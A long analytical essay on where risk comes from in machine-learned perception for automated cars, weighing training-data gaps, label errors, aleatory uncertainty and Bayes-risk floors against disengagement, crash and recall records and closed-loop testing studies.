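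Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, warn that labelling errors may affect some kinds of input more than others, and that software that rescales or converts images can introduce further errors. Computer-generated images reduce the labelling problem because the software that draws a pedestrian also records where the pedestrian is. However, these images may differ from real ones in appearance or in how often each situation occurs, so using them to avoid wrong labels may create a gap in the training data.

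A network can also get the right answers for the wrong reason. The National Academies committee describes a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 bears, 950 of them in snow, and 1,000 dogs, 50 of them in snow. The rule "snow means bear" is right for 95% of these images but wrong for every bear photographed without snow. Each of the four combinations of animal and background has at least 50 examples, so a completeness check would find nothing missing. The committee calls such shortcuts "a pervasive risk of statistical learning". Engineers who anticipate this one can choose training images in which snow is equally common behind both animals.

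Training also tends to sacrifice uncommon cases to common ones, because this lowers the average loss. Imagine a network too small to do well both by day and at dusk, and a training set with 9,800 pedestrians by day and 200 at dusk. Training can reach either of two results:

| | Missed by day | Missed at dusk | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 98 (1%) | 40 (20%) | 138 |
| Result B | 196 (2%) | 10 (5%) | 206 |

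Training would still select A with ten times as many images in the same proportions, because both totals would grow tenfold. If the engineers count each miss at dusk ten times, A's total is 498 and B's is 296, so training selects B without any new images. The committee notes that neglecting uncommon cases is especially harmful when those cases become more common, for example when a hospital with many military veterans adopts a system trained on a university hospital's patients.

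Small, deliberate changes to an input can cause errors even when the input stays very close to well-covered examples. Researchers have fooled vision systems by putting stickers on real objects and by changing an image's pixels. An image with altered pixels can be a tiny distance from a training image, so the nearness measure counts it as covered. The committee reported in 2025 that researchers had not got much beyond 70% accuracy on RobustBench, a benchmark for resistance to such attacks. Being near a training example protects against these errors only if the system gives similar outputs for similar inputs, and the committee says that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty doing this.

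Even accurate predictions can cause harm when the loss function leaves out what people care about. Varshney and Alemzadeh studied a system for approving loans for solar panels in rural India. Using applicants' surnames improved its accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made its decisions less fair, because surnames there strongly indicate religion and caste. A car's braking system would have the same problem if its loss function ignored injuries.

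Finally, the requirements may be wrong. Engineers have to translate a goal such as avoiding collisions into measurable properties of a detector, like the share of pedestrians it finds, and set a threshold for each. Burton and Herd call errors and omissions in this work *specification insufficiency*, in contrast to *performance insufficiency*, where a model generalises badly or reacts very differently to similar inputs. Suppose the labelling instructions for a pedestrian detector define a pedestrian as a person on foot. Annotators then mark every wheelchair user as "no pedestrian", and the detector learns to do the same. Adding thousands of images of wheelchair users with the same labels would make the detector repeat the error more consistently.

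A defender of the coverage argument could attribute some of these cases to gaps in the data. If all 1,000 bears had stood in snow, the training set would have had no bears on bare ground, and adding some might have prevented the shortcut. Many spurious correlations arise from missing combinations like this one. But nearly every image a car receives is new, including those it interprets correctly. Calling an error a gap just because the exact image was not in the training set would therefore apply to almost any failure, and would not help anyone decide which images to collect.

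### Which causes are epistemic

A cause can be epistemic without having anything to do with coverage, so the two versions of the claim need separate tests:

| Cause | Kind | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing situations | Epistemic | Examples of those situations |
| Wrong labels | Epistemic if someone can check them | Relabelling |
| Spurious correlation | Epistemic | Data that break the correlation |
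| Rare cases traded for common ones | Epistemic until someone measures the errors, then a known weakness | Heavier weights or a larger network |
| Small adversarial changes | Epistemic as to the network's weak points; the attack itself is a deliberate act | Training on altered inputs |
| Loss that ignores harm | Design decision | A loss that includes injuries |
| Wrong or missing requirement | Ontological if nobody thought of it; a value judgement if people disagree | Hazard analysis or a decision |
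| Ambiguous image | Aleatory, given the sensors | Another sensor or a lower speed |

Whether wrong labels count as epistemic or aleatory uncertainty depends on what a team can change. De Jong and colleagues swapped labels at random to raise *aleatory* uncertainty, which made sense because their networks could not distinguish a wrong label from an unpredictable outcome. Engineers who can look at the images again can tell which labels are wrong, so for them the same errors are a source of epistemic uncertainty.

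Some entries are known faults rather than uncertainties. Measuring that a detector misses 20% of pedestrians at dusk reduces the engineers' epistemic uncertainty, but the car remains dangerous at dusk until they change something. The automotive standard ISO 21448 separates discovering a hazard from correcting it. As Burton and Herd describe it, developers should discover as many as possible of the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, so that few remain unknown, and make those conditions safe.

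People can also disagree about values while accepting the same error rates as fact. For example, a carmaker may want fewer false alarms while a pedestrians' association wants fewer misses. Burton and Herd trace some specification insufficiencies to competing objectives like these, including different views of how much remaining risk is acceptable. More information may narrow such a dispute, but someone still has to decide it.

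### What researchers write about

The argument cannot settle what share of risk comes from gaps in the training data, so a count of causes would help. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) sorts 186 research papers by the kinds of uncertainty they discuss, allowing several kinds per paper. Safety and specification uncertainty appears in the most papers, 89 (48%). Environmental uncertainty and model uncertainty appear in 53 each, and aleatory uncertainty in 48. Model uncertainty includes most of what the survey calls epistemic. Data and distribution uncertainty, the category closest to gaps in training data, appears in 24 (13%).

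Khan, Beena and colleagues sorted papers by what the uncertainty affects, not by what causes it, so their survey is weaker evidence against the coverage argument than it first appears. They define safety and specification uncertainty as reduced confidence that a system meets its safety goals, and include work on inadequate testing. A paper about driving scenarios that testers failed to try would fit in that category, although its subject is a gap in coverage.

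The counts also depend on which papers were selected. The survey concentrated on chosen journals and conferences, many of them in software engineering, where specifications and testing are central topics. It covers cyber-physical systems in general, including many without a learned component. One author assigned the papers to categories, mostly from their abstracts. Above all, a count of papers measures what researchers study, so it can include a rare problem many times and omit a common cause of accidents that few researchers find interesting.

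### When test cars leave automated mode

California has the largest public record of problems in automated driving tests. Companies must report each *disengagement*, an occasion when a test car leaves automated mode because the technology fails or the driver takes over for safety. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, classified 14,778 reports from 2022 and 2023. They also summarise an earlier study of 5,731 disengagements from 2014 to 2018. Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, classified about 39,000, mostly from the years between. Their results, in per cent, are:

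| Reported cause | Earlier study | Kohanpour and colleagues | Khan, LeMaster and Najm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the surroundings | 21 | 10 | 17 |
| Predicting other road users | – | – | 24 |
| Planning the car's path | 35 | 17 | 21 |
| Controlling the car | 7 | 16 | 11 |
| Finding the car's own position | – | – | 9 |
| Hardware, software or system | 26 | 2 | 17 |
| Environment or other road users | 12 | 16 | 1 |
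| Driver took over | – | 39 | – |

A dash means that the study had no separate category for that cause. No row corresponds to gaps in training data. The categories mostly describe which function failed, and each function can fail for many reasons. A car may fail to detect an object because its training data contained nothing similar, because the training labels were wrong, or because a lens is dirty. An error in predicting another driver's path may even come from aleatory uncertainty, because that driver had not yet decided where to go. Khan, LeMaster and Najm say that their categories generally do not identify root causes.

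Gaps in the training data could explain more or less than the combined 41% for perception and prediction, where learned components are common. The maximum could be higher because planning and control may also use learned components. The actual share could be far lower because many perception and prediction errors may have nothing to do with missing data.

The percentages are unstable too. In Khan, LeMaster and Najm's data, planning fell from 30% of reports in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while system problems rose from 11% to 24%. One reason is that a few companies file most of the reports. Apple filed about 62% of them over the two years, so a change in its cars or its reporting habits could change every percentage. The 14,778 reports contained only 542 different descriptions, because companies reuse standard phrases. In the study by Kohanpour and colleagues, the largest category records only that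 the driver took over, not why.

Disengagements are also a weak measure of injury risk. Drivers initiated 86% of disengagements in 2022 and 2023, sometimes only as a precaution. Companies differ in what they report, and Waymo leaves out cases where its simulations show nothing bad would have happened. The newest reports cover more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, but the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* states that they are not designed for comparison.

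Khan, LeMaster and Najm's review also reports a study that is more informative about learned components. The study, of over 2,500 disengagements from 2021, attributed 69% to functional insufficiencies and 14% to faults such as software or hardware errors. In the rest, the cause was unclear or the system correctly handed over control. Half of the insufficiencies concerned the car's model of its surroundings, including missed objects, objects that were not there and wrongly predicted paths. This supports the view that most problems in these cars arise without a malfunction, but it does not show how many of those problems would have been prevented by more training data.

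### Crashes and recalls

Crash records are closer to actual harm. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, examined 1,493 crashes reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025 in which the automated driving system was active at some point in the last 30 seconds. Of these, 1,437 involved cars and other light vehicles:

| Type of crash | Number | How often something else hit the automated vehicle |
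|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 446 | 435 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 303 | 285 |
| Backing and miscellaneous | 287 | at least 191 |
| Forward impact, no other moving vehicle | 144 | – |
| Other types | 257 | not stated |

In the first three rows, something else ran into the automated vehicle in at least 911 crashes, 63% of the 1,437. The automated vehicle was stopped in about 60% of the crashes with its system engaged. Many of these crashes probably had little to do with gaps in the vehicle's training data, although a car that stops for no good reason can contribute to a rear-end crash.

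The 144 forward impacts are better candidates. About three quarters involved stationary or other objects, and 21 involved pedestrians or animals. But Wiacek's categories describe how the vehicles moved, and a car could hit an object because it failed to detect the object or because it planned badly after detecting it. A scratched bumper also counts the same as a serious injury in these figures, so they cannot show which causes contribute most to risk.

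Recalls are rarer, but manufacturers have to describe the defect. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) counts automated driving recalls by company and year without classifying their causes, so the causes have to come from individual filings. A June 2026 recall about freeway construction zones shows how hard it would be to classify them. Waymo told NHTSA (2026) that its system had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the zone. The first would be a planning problem, and the second might be a gap in the data.

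In December 2025, Zoox reported to NHTSA (2025) that its cars were crossing lane lines at intersections for several reasons. A first software update had corrected only some of the cases. A Zoox recall described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) fits the coverage argument best. It followed an encounter with heavy smoke, the only such event the company had experienced. But the remedy improved an existing ability to detect and respond to smoke, so the designers had evidently considered smoke before. Only Zoox can say whether their training data lacked smoke of that density.

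### A count that would test the claim

Companies could use records they already hold to estimate the share of failures caused by gaps in the training data. They would take random samples of failures and successes, and search the training data for a situation similar to each one. The share of failures with no similar example is an upper limit on the share that gaps caused. Companies need the successes for comparison, because systems often succeed in unfamiliar situations too.

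Suppose that 30% of the failures have no similar training example. If 25% of the successes also lack one, unfamiliar situations are only slightly more dangerous than familiar ones, and filling every gap would prevent about 7% of failures. If only 1% of the successes lack one, filling the gaps would prevent about 29%. Both figures assume that failures are rare and that the detector would perform as well in the filled gaps as it does elsewhere. To convert them into shares of risk, the company would weight each failure by the harm it caused or could have caused.

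The result would still depend on what counts as similar, so the company should fix the standard before looking at the failures.

### Which version of the claim survives

The claim that risk comes mainly from gaps in the training data does not hold in general. It requires comparing the risk from those gaps with the risk from other sources, and neither its premises nor these counts of papers, disengagements, crashes and recalls provide that comparison. The claim may well be true of a particular system, such as a car whose makers let it drive at night without having collected any night-time images.

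The claim that risk is mainly epistemic is harder to refute, because wrong labels, spurious correlations and undiscovered weaknesses all involve things that people could find out. It is probably true of many systems early in development, when nobody has looked for most of their failures. It becomes less accurate as engineers discover weaknesses and accept them. It also has limited practical use, since a team that knows only that its problem is epistemic cannot tell whether to relabel old images or collect new ones.

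The premises support a narrower claim, that gaps in the training data are a source of risk and that average accuracy tends to hide it. They also support the claim that gaps can be the main source of risk where unfamiliar situations are frequent enough or failures in them are severe enough.

Even when a team knows its largest source of risk, working on that source first may not reduce risk the most. Suppose gaps in the training data cause 60% of a car's risk and wrong labels cause 10%. A month spent collecting rare situations might remove a thirtieth of the risk from gaps, which is 2% of the total. A month of relabelling might remove half of the risk from wrong labels, which is 5% of the total. The team should therefore relabel first. It should then estimate again, because the easiest labelling errors will be gone and another month of relabelling will probably remove less risk.

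## What stays uncertain when coverage is complete

Suppose the training data contained every input the car's camera could ever produce. Nobody can achieve this, but imagining it shows which errors better coverage could remove and which would remain. The result depends on how many labels each input has, so the thought experiment has two steps.

### One label for every input

In the first step, every possible image of the road ahead has exactly one label, which records whether a pedestrian stepped out in the next few seconds. This dataset has perfect coverage even by nearness, the strictest measure, because every new image is identical to a training image.

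The learner still cannot tell whether a rule or chance determines the labels. Imagine one world where a fixed rule determines every label, perhaps with no visible pattern, and another where a coin toss determines each label. Both worlds can produce the same table of images and labels, and if all conceivable rules are equally likely, they produce it with the same probability, so the table is no evidence for either. The difference appears only when an image turns up a second time, because a learner that has memorised the table is then always right in the first world and wrong half the time in the second.

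Barber (2020) proved a related result in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* When no input occurs twice in a sample, no method can reliably narrow down the probability of a label without assumptions about the data, however large the sample is. If the true probability is one half for every input, a 90% confidence interval must have an average length of at least 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1.

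Real models avoid this problem by assuming that similar inputs have similar probabilities. If a pedestrian stepped out in 3 of 100 nearly identical images, a model will estimate about a 3% chance of it happening in another such image. *JUCAL* calls this reasonable as long as the true probabilities vary little between almost identical inputs. But the outcome might depend on a small detail, such as which way a person is looking, and the model would then treat a predictable outcome as random.

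A second, independent label for each input makes this assumption unnecessary. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two equally common sorts of image, and code the labels as 1 for "stepped out" and 0 for "did not":

| | Average label | Pairs of labels that match | Covariance of the two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: one sort is always 1, the other always 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.25 |
| Chance: every label is a coin toss | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |

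The variance of a single label is 0.25 in both rows. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* that if a model's predictions for pairs of labels on the same input are correct on average over the inputs it cannot distinguish, the predicted covariance between the two labels is the epistemic part of this variance, and the rest is aleatory. If engineers have only one label per image and use it twice, every pair matches, the covariance is 0.25 in both rows, and the method can estimate only the total variance.

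*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) also requires several independent labels per input for its guarantee, and notes that crowdsourcing can sometimes supply them. Engineers can ask any number of annotators "Is this a person?", but they can't collect several independent labels for "Did this person step out?" because each moment on the road happens only once.

### Unlimited labels for every input

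In the second step, every input has an unlimited number of independent labels. The learner now knows the exact probability $\eta(x)$ that a pedestrian steps out after image $x$, so no epistemic uncertainty about these probabilities remains. It must still give one answer per image. The answer "yes" is wrong with probability $1-\eta(x)$ and "no" is wrong with probability $\eta(x)$, so the better answer is wrong with whichever probability is smaller. Averaging over all images gives the Bayes risk:

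$$R(h^*) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\min(\eta(x),\, 1-\eta(x))\big]$$

Suppose the probability is 0 in 90% of images, 0.03 in 9% and 0.4 in the remaining 1%. The floor is then 0.09 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.0067, or 67 errors in 10,000 images, 40 of them from the rarest group.

This formula counts both kinds of error equally, which a braking car should not do. If action $a$ costs $c(a, y)$ when the outcome is $y$, the lowest expected cost that any decision rule can reach is

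$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_a \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, c(a, y)\Big]$$

Suppose a car's camera shows a particular view of a van parked beside the pavement, and a pedestrian steps out in 3% of the cases with that view. A collision counts as a loss of 1,000 and needless braking as a loss of 1. The most accurate prediction is that nobody will step out, which is right 97% of the time, but a car that acted on it would have an expected loss of 0.03 × 1,000 = 30. If braking always prevents the collision, its expected loss is 0.97 × 1 = 0.97, and braking is better whenever the probability of a pedestrian stepping out exceeds 1 in 1,001.

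Braking is the right choice, but it still has an expected loss of 0.97, which no amount of further data about this view would reduce. If braking prevents only nine in ten collisions, the remaining collision risk adds 0.03 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 3, for a total of 3.97.

### Where the variation comes from

The National Academies committee names measurement noise, annotation noise and unmeasured aspects of the environment as causes of aleatory uncertainty. These and similar causes take several forms in a braking car.

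*Sensor noise* is worst in the dark. Light arrives in separate photons, and the number reaching a pixel fluctuates by about the square root of the average. A pixel that averages 10,000 photons varies by about 1%, while one that averages 100 varies by about 10%. At night, a camera can therefore record visibly different images of identical scenes, or the same image of two different scenes.

*Hidden objects* leave no trace in the image. The committee's examples are objects around a corner or behind another vehicle, where a detector can at best report how often someone is there.

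Other people's choices add uncertainty even when everyone is in full view. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, explains that one past path can lead to several plausible futures because the intentions of other road users are unknown. A good predictor therefore reports several possible paths with their probabilities.

*Ambiguous labels* arise when annotators cannot agree on what an image shows. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, trace the disagreement to blur, distance, darkness and partly hidden figures, and also to definitions. Labelling guides commonly count someone on a bicycle as a pedestrian if one foot is on the ground, but the foot may not be visible. Asking annotators whether an image shows a human being, they score its ambiguity as

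$$\alpha = 1 - (1-u)\,\lvert 2s - 1\rvert$$

where $u$ is the share of annotators who cannot tell and $s$ is the share of "yes" among the rest. If six of ten annotators answer "yes", two "no" and two cannot tell, the ambiguity is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

Schwirten and colleagues then trained a pedestrian detector without the images of people whose model-estimated ambiguity scores were 0.65 or more. The detector raised fewer false alarms but found slightly fewer pedestrians, with the greatest loss among heavily hidden ones. They recommend such pruning, with checks that the data stay representative. For automatic braking, the tradeoff looks doubtful because partly hidden pedestrians are among those the car most needs to detect. Removing ambiguous people from the test data also improved every performance measure, but it doesn't make the detector better at finding pedestrians on the road.

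*Friction and hardware* still matter after the detector has run. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s², and about 28 metres if a slippery road halves that deceleration. Worn tyres and differences between brakes vary the distance further, and even a perfect prediction of the pedestrian would not reduce any of this uncertainty.

### Measuring the floor

Nobody knows $\eta(x)$ for real images, but researchers can estimate it by asking many people to label the same image and taking the share who give each answer. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates the Bayes risk by averaging the minority share over all images. If 45 of 50 people see an animal and five see a vehicle, the image's minority share is 0.1.

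The method underestimates the floor when each image has too few annotators. For a truly fifty-fifty image, the correct contribution is 0.5. With one annotator per image, the minority share is always zero, so the estimated floor is zero too, just as a single label hid the coin tosses in the thought experiment. With two annotators, the minority share for a fifty-fifty image averages 0.25, and with 50 it averages 0.44.

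Ishida and colleagues estimated that the lowest possible error for sorting small grey pictures of clothing into two groups was 3.48%. When they tested an ordinary neural network against labels drawn at random from the annotators' answers, its error was 3.85%. So about nine tenths of its measured error came from disagreement among the annotators, which no network could have predicted from these pictures.

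For CIFAR-10, an estimate of the Bayes risk, the lowest error any classifier can achieve, was higher than the error of the best network, a Vision Transformer. The estimate used labels from about 50 people for each test image. The result seemed impossible, but these labels had been produced differently from the original ones. The makers of CIFAR-10 had searched the internet for pictures of each category and then shrunk them to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the later annotators saw only the shrunken versions and had to name the category themselves. Their answers therefore measured how hard tiny pictures are for people to classify, rather than the Bayes risk for the original labels.

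Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose a correction in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*. They rank the images by the share of people who chose "animal", then adjust these shares to fit one original label per image without changing the order. They prove that the estimate approaches the true floor as the number of images grows, if the people's answers rank the images correctly. On CIFAR-10, the correction lowered the estimate to a level far more plausible given the network's error of 0.05%.

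They also show that adjusting the probabilities to match the outcomes on average is not enough. If half of all images show animals and every image is perfectly clear, a predictor that always answers "50%" matches the outcomes on average. The floor calculated from its answers would be 50%, although the true floor is zero.

For object detection, where annotators must also draw boxes, disagreement is much greater. In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) used 5,000 images that annotators had labelled twice, taken from LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 object categories. They estimated that contradictions between the labels limit any detector to between 62.6 and 67.5 out of 100 on a standard score, and the best detectors were already near the top of that range. They concluded that current models have enough capacity for the task, but a safer conclusion is that this test can no longer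 reveal improvements. Much of the disagreement comes from missed objects and wrong categories, which annotators could correct.

None of these estimates covers what a pedestrian will do next. Researchers can test predictions of that only by comparing them with what happened. In *NightSteps* (2026), people who said they held driving licences watched night-time video from six cities and predicted whether pedestrians would cross the road. On average, they were right about 88% of 115 potential crossings, with accuracy ranging from 80% in Buenos Aires to 92% in New York City. They anticipated about 86% of the crossings that took place, and about a quarter of the crossings they predicted did not happen.

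The Bayes risk cannot exceed the error of any actual forecaster, so for scenes like these it is probably not much above 12%. It could be far lower, because software might use cues that people overlook. With only 115 cases, the 12% figure could be off by several percentage points.

### When a run goes worse than the average

Even someone who knew the floor exactly could not say how many failures a particular car or fleet will have. As Varshney and Alemzadeh warn, a finite run can go much worse than the average, even with the best possible predictor. When failures are rare and independent, the probability of exactly $k$ failures in a run with $\lambda$ expected failures is

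$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

With 2 failures expected, this gives:

| Failures in the run | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 13.5% | 27.1% | 27.1% | 18.0% | 9.0% | 5.3% |

If 100 towns each ran the same fleet for a year, about five of them would see five or more failures and about 13 would see none. A town in either group would learn little about the cars from its own record alone. Five failures would still be some evidence that the estimate of two was too low, because a town is nearly five times as likely to see exactly five failures when the true average is five as when it is two.

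Failures that share a cause make bad runs more common. If each troublesome icy morning caused two failures and the average stayed at 2, the chance of five or more would rise from about 5% to 8%. Over longer runs, the number of failures varies less relative to its average. A fleet with 200 expected failures will usually have between 172 and 228, and 500 would be practically impossible.

Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest a kind of safety margin for cases where a run might draw most of its inputs from one part of the input space. Under this approach, engineers choose the predictor $h$ with the smallest worst-case excess risk, $\max_\theta\,(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta))$, where $\theta$ is the unknown conditions of the run, $R(h,\theta)$ is the risk of $h$ in those conditions, and $R^*(\theta)$ is the lowest risk possible there.

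Suppose one predictor has a risk of 1 in dry weeks and 10 in icy weeks, another has 2 and 5, and the lowest possible risks are 1 and 4. The largest excess over these minimums is 6 for the first predictor and 1 for the second, so the rule selects the second. If nine weeks in ten are dry, the first has the lower average risk, 1.9 against 2.3. The safety margin therefore raises the average risk in an ordinary year, and it gives no protection against bad luck within a given kind of week.

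### Whether a better sensor would remove the randomness

Someone might object that little on a road is truly random, since the right sensor would show whether a person is behind the van. Most uncertainty on the road does resemble that of a die roll, which Haußmann and colleagues say more detail would make predictable. They contrast the die with radioactive decay, which standard quantum mechanics treats as random no matter what anyone measures.

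The objection is correct, but the Bayes risk belongs to the given inputs, and a new sensor changes them. An extra input can never raise the floor, since the best predictor could simply ignore it. How much it helps depends on what it reveals. Suppose somebody is behind the van on 10% of passes and steps out on 30% of those occasions, which gives the same 3% as before. If braking still prevents nine collisions in ten, the expected costs are:

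| What the car knows | Needless braking | Collisions despite braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera view | 0.97 | 3 | 3.97 |
| Also whether somebody is behind the van | 0.07 | 3 | 3.07 |
| Also whether that person will step out | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A sensor that can detect a person behind the van removes most of the needless braking, but the person's choice remains unknown. Even perfect foresight would remove only 0.97 of the 3.97, because the rest comes from the brakes. A sensor could reduce that part too if it warned the car early enough to brake sooner.

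The committee recommends that engineers trace each source of aleatory uncertainty and ask whether better sensors or annotation could reduce it. Until they fit a new sensor, though, the car has to drive with the uncertainty that the old one leaves.

### Slowing down

The word "irreducible" can also suggest that engineers must accept the harm along with the uncertainty. In fact it describes only the prediction. Imagine that a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react before braking at a constant rate:

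| Speed | Road | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | Dry | 20.7 m | 32 km/h |
| 50 km/h | Slippery | 34.5 m | 42 km/h |
| 30 km/h | Dry | 9.1 m | Stops in time |
| 30 km/h | Slippery | 14.1 m | Stops in time |

The car at 30 km/h predicts the pedestrian no better than the one at 50 km/h. Its lower speed also protects against uncertainty about how slippery the road is, because it stops in time whether the road is slippery or not.

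Suppose slowing down beside the van adds a loss of 0.2 for the delay, but lets the car avoid 99 of 100 collisions by braking only when somebody appears. If pedestrians behave as before, the most accurate prediction is still wrong 3% of the time, but the slower car's expected loss is 0.2 + 0.03 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.5, compared with 3.97 for braking hard at every such van.

Slowing down can also improve the inputs. The committee describes a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. It should slow down and move closer until it can recognise the object, and at night it could also turn up its headlights. The committee considers the best policy to be usually a combination of more sensing and more caution.

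Other changes reduce the harm without relying on the car's software. A city can ban parking next to crossings so that fewer pedestrians step out from behind vans, and a carmaker can fit a softer front end so that a collision injures pedestrians less.

Caution makes sense only where the danger is large enough. With the figures above, slowing down is better than driving at full speed wherever a pedestrian steps out more often than about once in 5,000 passes. Below that rate, the time lost outweighs the harm from the collisions that slowing down would prevent.

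## Whether the whole cyber-physical system should be the unit of analysis

Lowering a car's speed, fitting a softer front end and banning parking beside a crossing all reduce harm without improving a single prediction. If the risk can fall this much while the detector stays the same, perhaps analysts should study the whole cyber-physical system instead of its learned component. The argument for doing so has four premises:

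1. Harm is a state of the world, not an output of a component.
2. The same error matters in one state of the world and not in another.
3. Errors feed back into later inputs and persist over time.
4. A hazard can arise although every part meets its specification.

The conclusion is that analysts should judge the safety of the whole machine in its surroundings, with the people who use it.

### From an output to a harm

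An image wrongly labelled "no pedestrian" injures nobody by itself, so control engineers define safety by states of the world. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, do this for a car that follows another along a lane. With $d_L$ for the car's distance from the centre of the lane and $d_F$ for its distance from the car ahead, a state is unsafe if

$$|d_L| \ge \frac{L}{2} \quad \text{or} \quad d_F \le W$$

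where $L$ is the width of the lane and $W$ is the distance at which the cars touch. Images and labels do not appear in this definition. An error matters only if it helps to bring the car into an unsafe state.

Whether a perception error causes harm depends on the state the car is in. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian for half a second while the car travels at 50 km/h. The car covers 7 metres in that time and needs another 14 to stop on a dry road. The error has no consequences if the pedestrian is 60 metres away when it begins, but at 18 metres the car has only 11 metres left to brake and hits the person at about 22 km/h. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, extend the point to robots, where a small difference in position or material can turn a safe action into a dangerous one. A loss function could give more weight to misses at short range, but engineers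 cannot choose the weights without knowing the car's speed and how well it brakes.

A machine can also be dangerous even when every part meets its specification. Suppose a car's detector has to recognise pedestrians from 50 metres away, its software has to react within half a second, and its brakes have to stop it from 70 km/h within 45 metres. If each part only just meets its requirement, the car travels almost 10 metres before it starts to brake, so it needs about 55 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 23 km/h. Tightening any one of the three requirements would solve the problem, but nobody would notice the problem without checking the requirements together.

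A car's log can make events look safer than they were. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, describes a car that must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian jumps out of the way, and the log shows that the car kept its distance. To recognise the near miss, someone has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.

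### Misses that persist

An average error rate also doesn't show how errors are spread over time. Suppose two detectors each miss a pedestrian in 1% of frames, so they get the same score in a test on single frames, and suppose a collision needs five misses in a row. The first detector's misses are independent, so the chance of five in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. The second misses the same 1% of pedestrians in every frame and detects the rest in every frame, so its chance is one in 100.

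Real detectors lie somewhere between these extremes. If $r$ is the chance that a miss in one frame leads to a miss in the next, the chance of missing five given frames is $0.01 \times r^4$:

| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Chance of five misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10 billion |
| 20% | 1 in 62,500 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,600 |
| 90% | 1 in 152 |
| 100% (same pedestrians every time) | 1 in 100 |

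Looking again soon removes the effect of a detector's independent misses, which act like aleatory noise. But if the detector cannot recognise people in wheelchairs and the engineers do not know this, their uncertainty is epistemic, and it does not help for the car to look 40 times.

Engineers can estimate $r$ from recorded video without building a car, so this example supports testing on sequences rather than testing the whole system. But recorded video cannot show how an error changes the next input, because every image comes from a car that a human driver kept in its lane. In a *closed loop*, a component's output changes the world and therefore the component's next input. A heading error of one degree moves a car at 70 km/h sideways by 34 centimetres every second. After about four and a half seconds, the car is 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. Its camera now shows the road from an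 angle that is rare in the training data, because careful human drivers seldom produce it, so the next error may be larger.

### Tests with and without the loop

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared offline and online testing of three neural networks that steer a car from camera images. Offline, they compared each network's steering angles with the correct ones on fixed sequences of images. Online, they let each network steer a simulated car and counted a safety violation if the car strayed 1.5 metres or more from the centre of its lane. They tested more than 700 scenarios in about 350 hours of simulation.

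The offline tests missed many of the violations, because each steering error was small and the errors only added up once the network was steering. However, every large offline error corresponded to a severe violation online. Ul Haq and colleagues searched for conditions, such as particular roads or weather, under which offline tests could replace online ones, but they found none where they could expect the two to agree with a probability above 71%.

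Simulated images might have distorted these results, so the researchers first matched simulated sequences with real ones. For two networks, the average errors on the simulated and real sequences differed by no more than 2.5 degrees in about 96% of cases, but for the third network this was true in only 66%. Errors also accumulate easily in steering, so the difference between the two tests may be smaller for a pedestrian detector.

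In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied newer driving software that plans a path several seconds ahead. They collected published scores from open-loop tests and from a simulator in which other road users react. For seven planners, they compared the simulator's driving score with the distance between the planned path and a human driver's path. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, although the scores they list give about −0.14. With only seven planners, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

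NAVSIM, a newer open-loop test, predicted closed-loop performance much better. It scores whether the planned path would hit something or leave the road, and how much progress the car would make. Across eight planners, its rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score was 0.90. A test of the planner alone can therefore predict its closed-loop ranking fairly well if the test measures the consequences of a path rather than its resemblance to human driving.

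However, the simulator's driving score only partly measures safety. The score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5. In one version of the test, driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7, so doing so twice lowers the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian once. NAVSIM's measure of collision avoidance had a correlation of only 0.45 with the driving score, partly because all eight planners' collision-avoidance scores were between 97.8 and 99.5.

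SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision measure, fell from third place in NAVSIM to fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for slow driving, but the version of the test they used for this comparison records slow driving separately. Repeated runs of the same planner can also differ by about 5 points out of 100, which could change some of the ranks.

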